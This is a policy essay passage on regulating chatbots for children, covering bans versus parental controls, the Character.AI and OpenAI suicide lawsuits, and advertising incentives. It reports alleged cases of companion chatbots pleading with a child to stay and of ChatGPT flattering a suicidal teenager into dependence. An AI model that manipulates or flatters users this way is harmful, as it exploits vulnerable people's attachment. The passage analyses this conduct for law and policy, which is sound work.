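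ITIF prefers the first approach, though it considers the bill flawed. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that parental controls accommodate differences between families better than bans do. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) adds that bans often cover general-purpose chatbots and force companies to check users' ages. The French survey weakens the case for relying on parents, because many parents didn't know how often their younger children used AI, and few have used the supervision tools on social media.

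A ban that covers only romantic companions would be too narrow. The UK plans one for under-18s, but McStay (2026) says in *Intimate Functionality* that teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a partner. A rule on specific features could apply to both kinds of chatbot without restricting homework help.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She said the company had designed and marketed predatory chatbots to minors. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful death claim, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

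Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, as *Are Character AI's chatbots protected speech?* notes from the ruling. Conway therefore treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where she complained about ideas or expressions in the conversations. This is the logic of the Snapchat speed filter case, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. A message such as "please don't leave me" is an expression, but it may also be the predictable result of how the company trained the chatbot.

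Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. FIRE, a free speech group, urged her to allow an immediate appeal. It argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that AI output deserves the same protection as expression people create with any other tool.

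FIRE's comparison is persuasive when someone uses a chatbot to write a speech or look up a political argument. It is weaker when a companion chatbot begs a child to stay, because the child didn't use the chatbot to express that plea. If higher courts protect chatbot output as speech, a ban on simulated affection would be hard to defend because it depends on the content of the output. A memory limit would be easier to defend because it applies regardless of topic.

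Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others on confidential terms, so no higher court will decide these questions in her case. Conway's order remains an early trial court ruling that other judges do not have to follow.

The lawsuits against OpenAI focus more on training. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. They blame features of GPT-4o, including its memory, human-like empathy and flattery, for their son's dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against the company in California that month.

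If a Californian court treats ChatGPT as a product and applies the risk-utility test, much will depend on whether it examines the whole chatbot or one part of its design. OpenAI could fairly easily defend ChatGPT as a whole, because it helps people with many tasks, but would find it harder to defend a design that flatters suicidal teenagers. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, would settle whether ChatGPT is a product by applying product liability law to AI systems.

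### Whether chatbots repeat the history of social media

In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI shares five features that made social media harmful: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation. Advertising led platforms to prioritise engagement and collect more personal data. It could have the same effect on chatbots, and users might not be able to tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because the toaster is good or because the manufacturer paid.

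The prediction about advertising has held up well. OpenAI decided in January 2026 to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Goutbeek (2026) of the European Policy Centre argues that this brings social media's incentives to a technology whose risks are harder to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of conversation costs the company 10 cents to run. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves it $19 after ten hours but only $15 after 50. If a free user sees advertisements worth 30 cents an hour, the company earns $2 after ten hours and $10 after 50. Advertising therefore gives the company a reason to prolong conversations, though a subscription company may still want users to feel too attached to cancel.

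Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private, so they don't spread unless someone posts them elsewhere. More importantly, a student who gives up ChatGPT doesn't lose touch with classmates who keep using it, so the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured on campuses largely disappears, and competition and individual choice have a better chance of working. A chatbot also poses dangers that a feed of other people's posts doesn't, such as giving a suicidal teenager a harmful answer of its own. A legislator who copied the rules for feeds might limit screen time but fail to regulate the chatbot's answers.

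Schneier and Sanders mostly recommend remedies other than design rules, including competition law, limits on advertising and publicly funded AI. In their later essay, they suggest taxing AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, which would help fund public services but wouldn't necessarily change how a chatbot behaves. In both essays, they also call for data portability, so that people can move the information one assistant has about them to another.

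Portability could work better for chatbots than for platforms, because a user who switches chatbots doesn't have to leave a network of friends behind. It would help less for someone who thinks of a particular chatbot as a friend, because a rival could import every remembered conversation and still not feel like the same companion.
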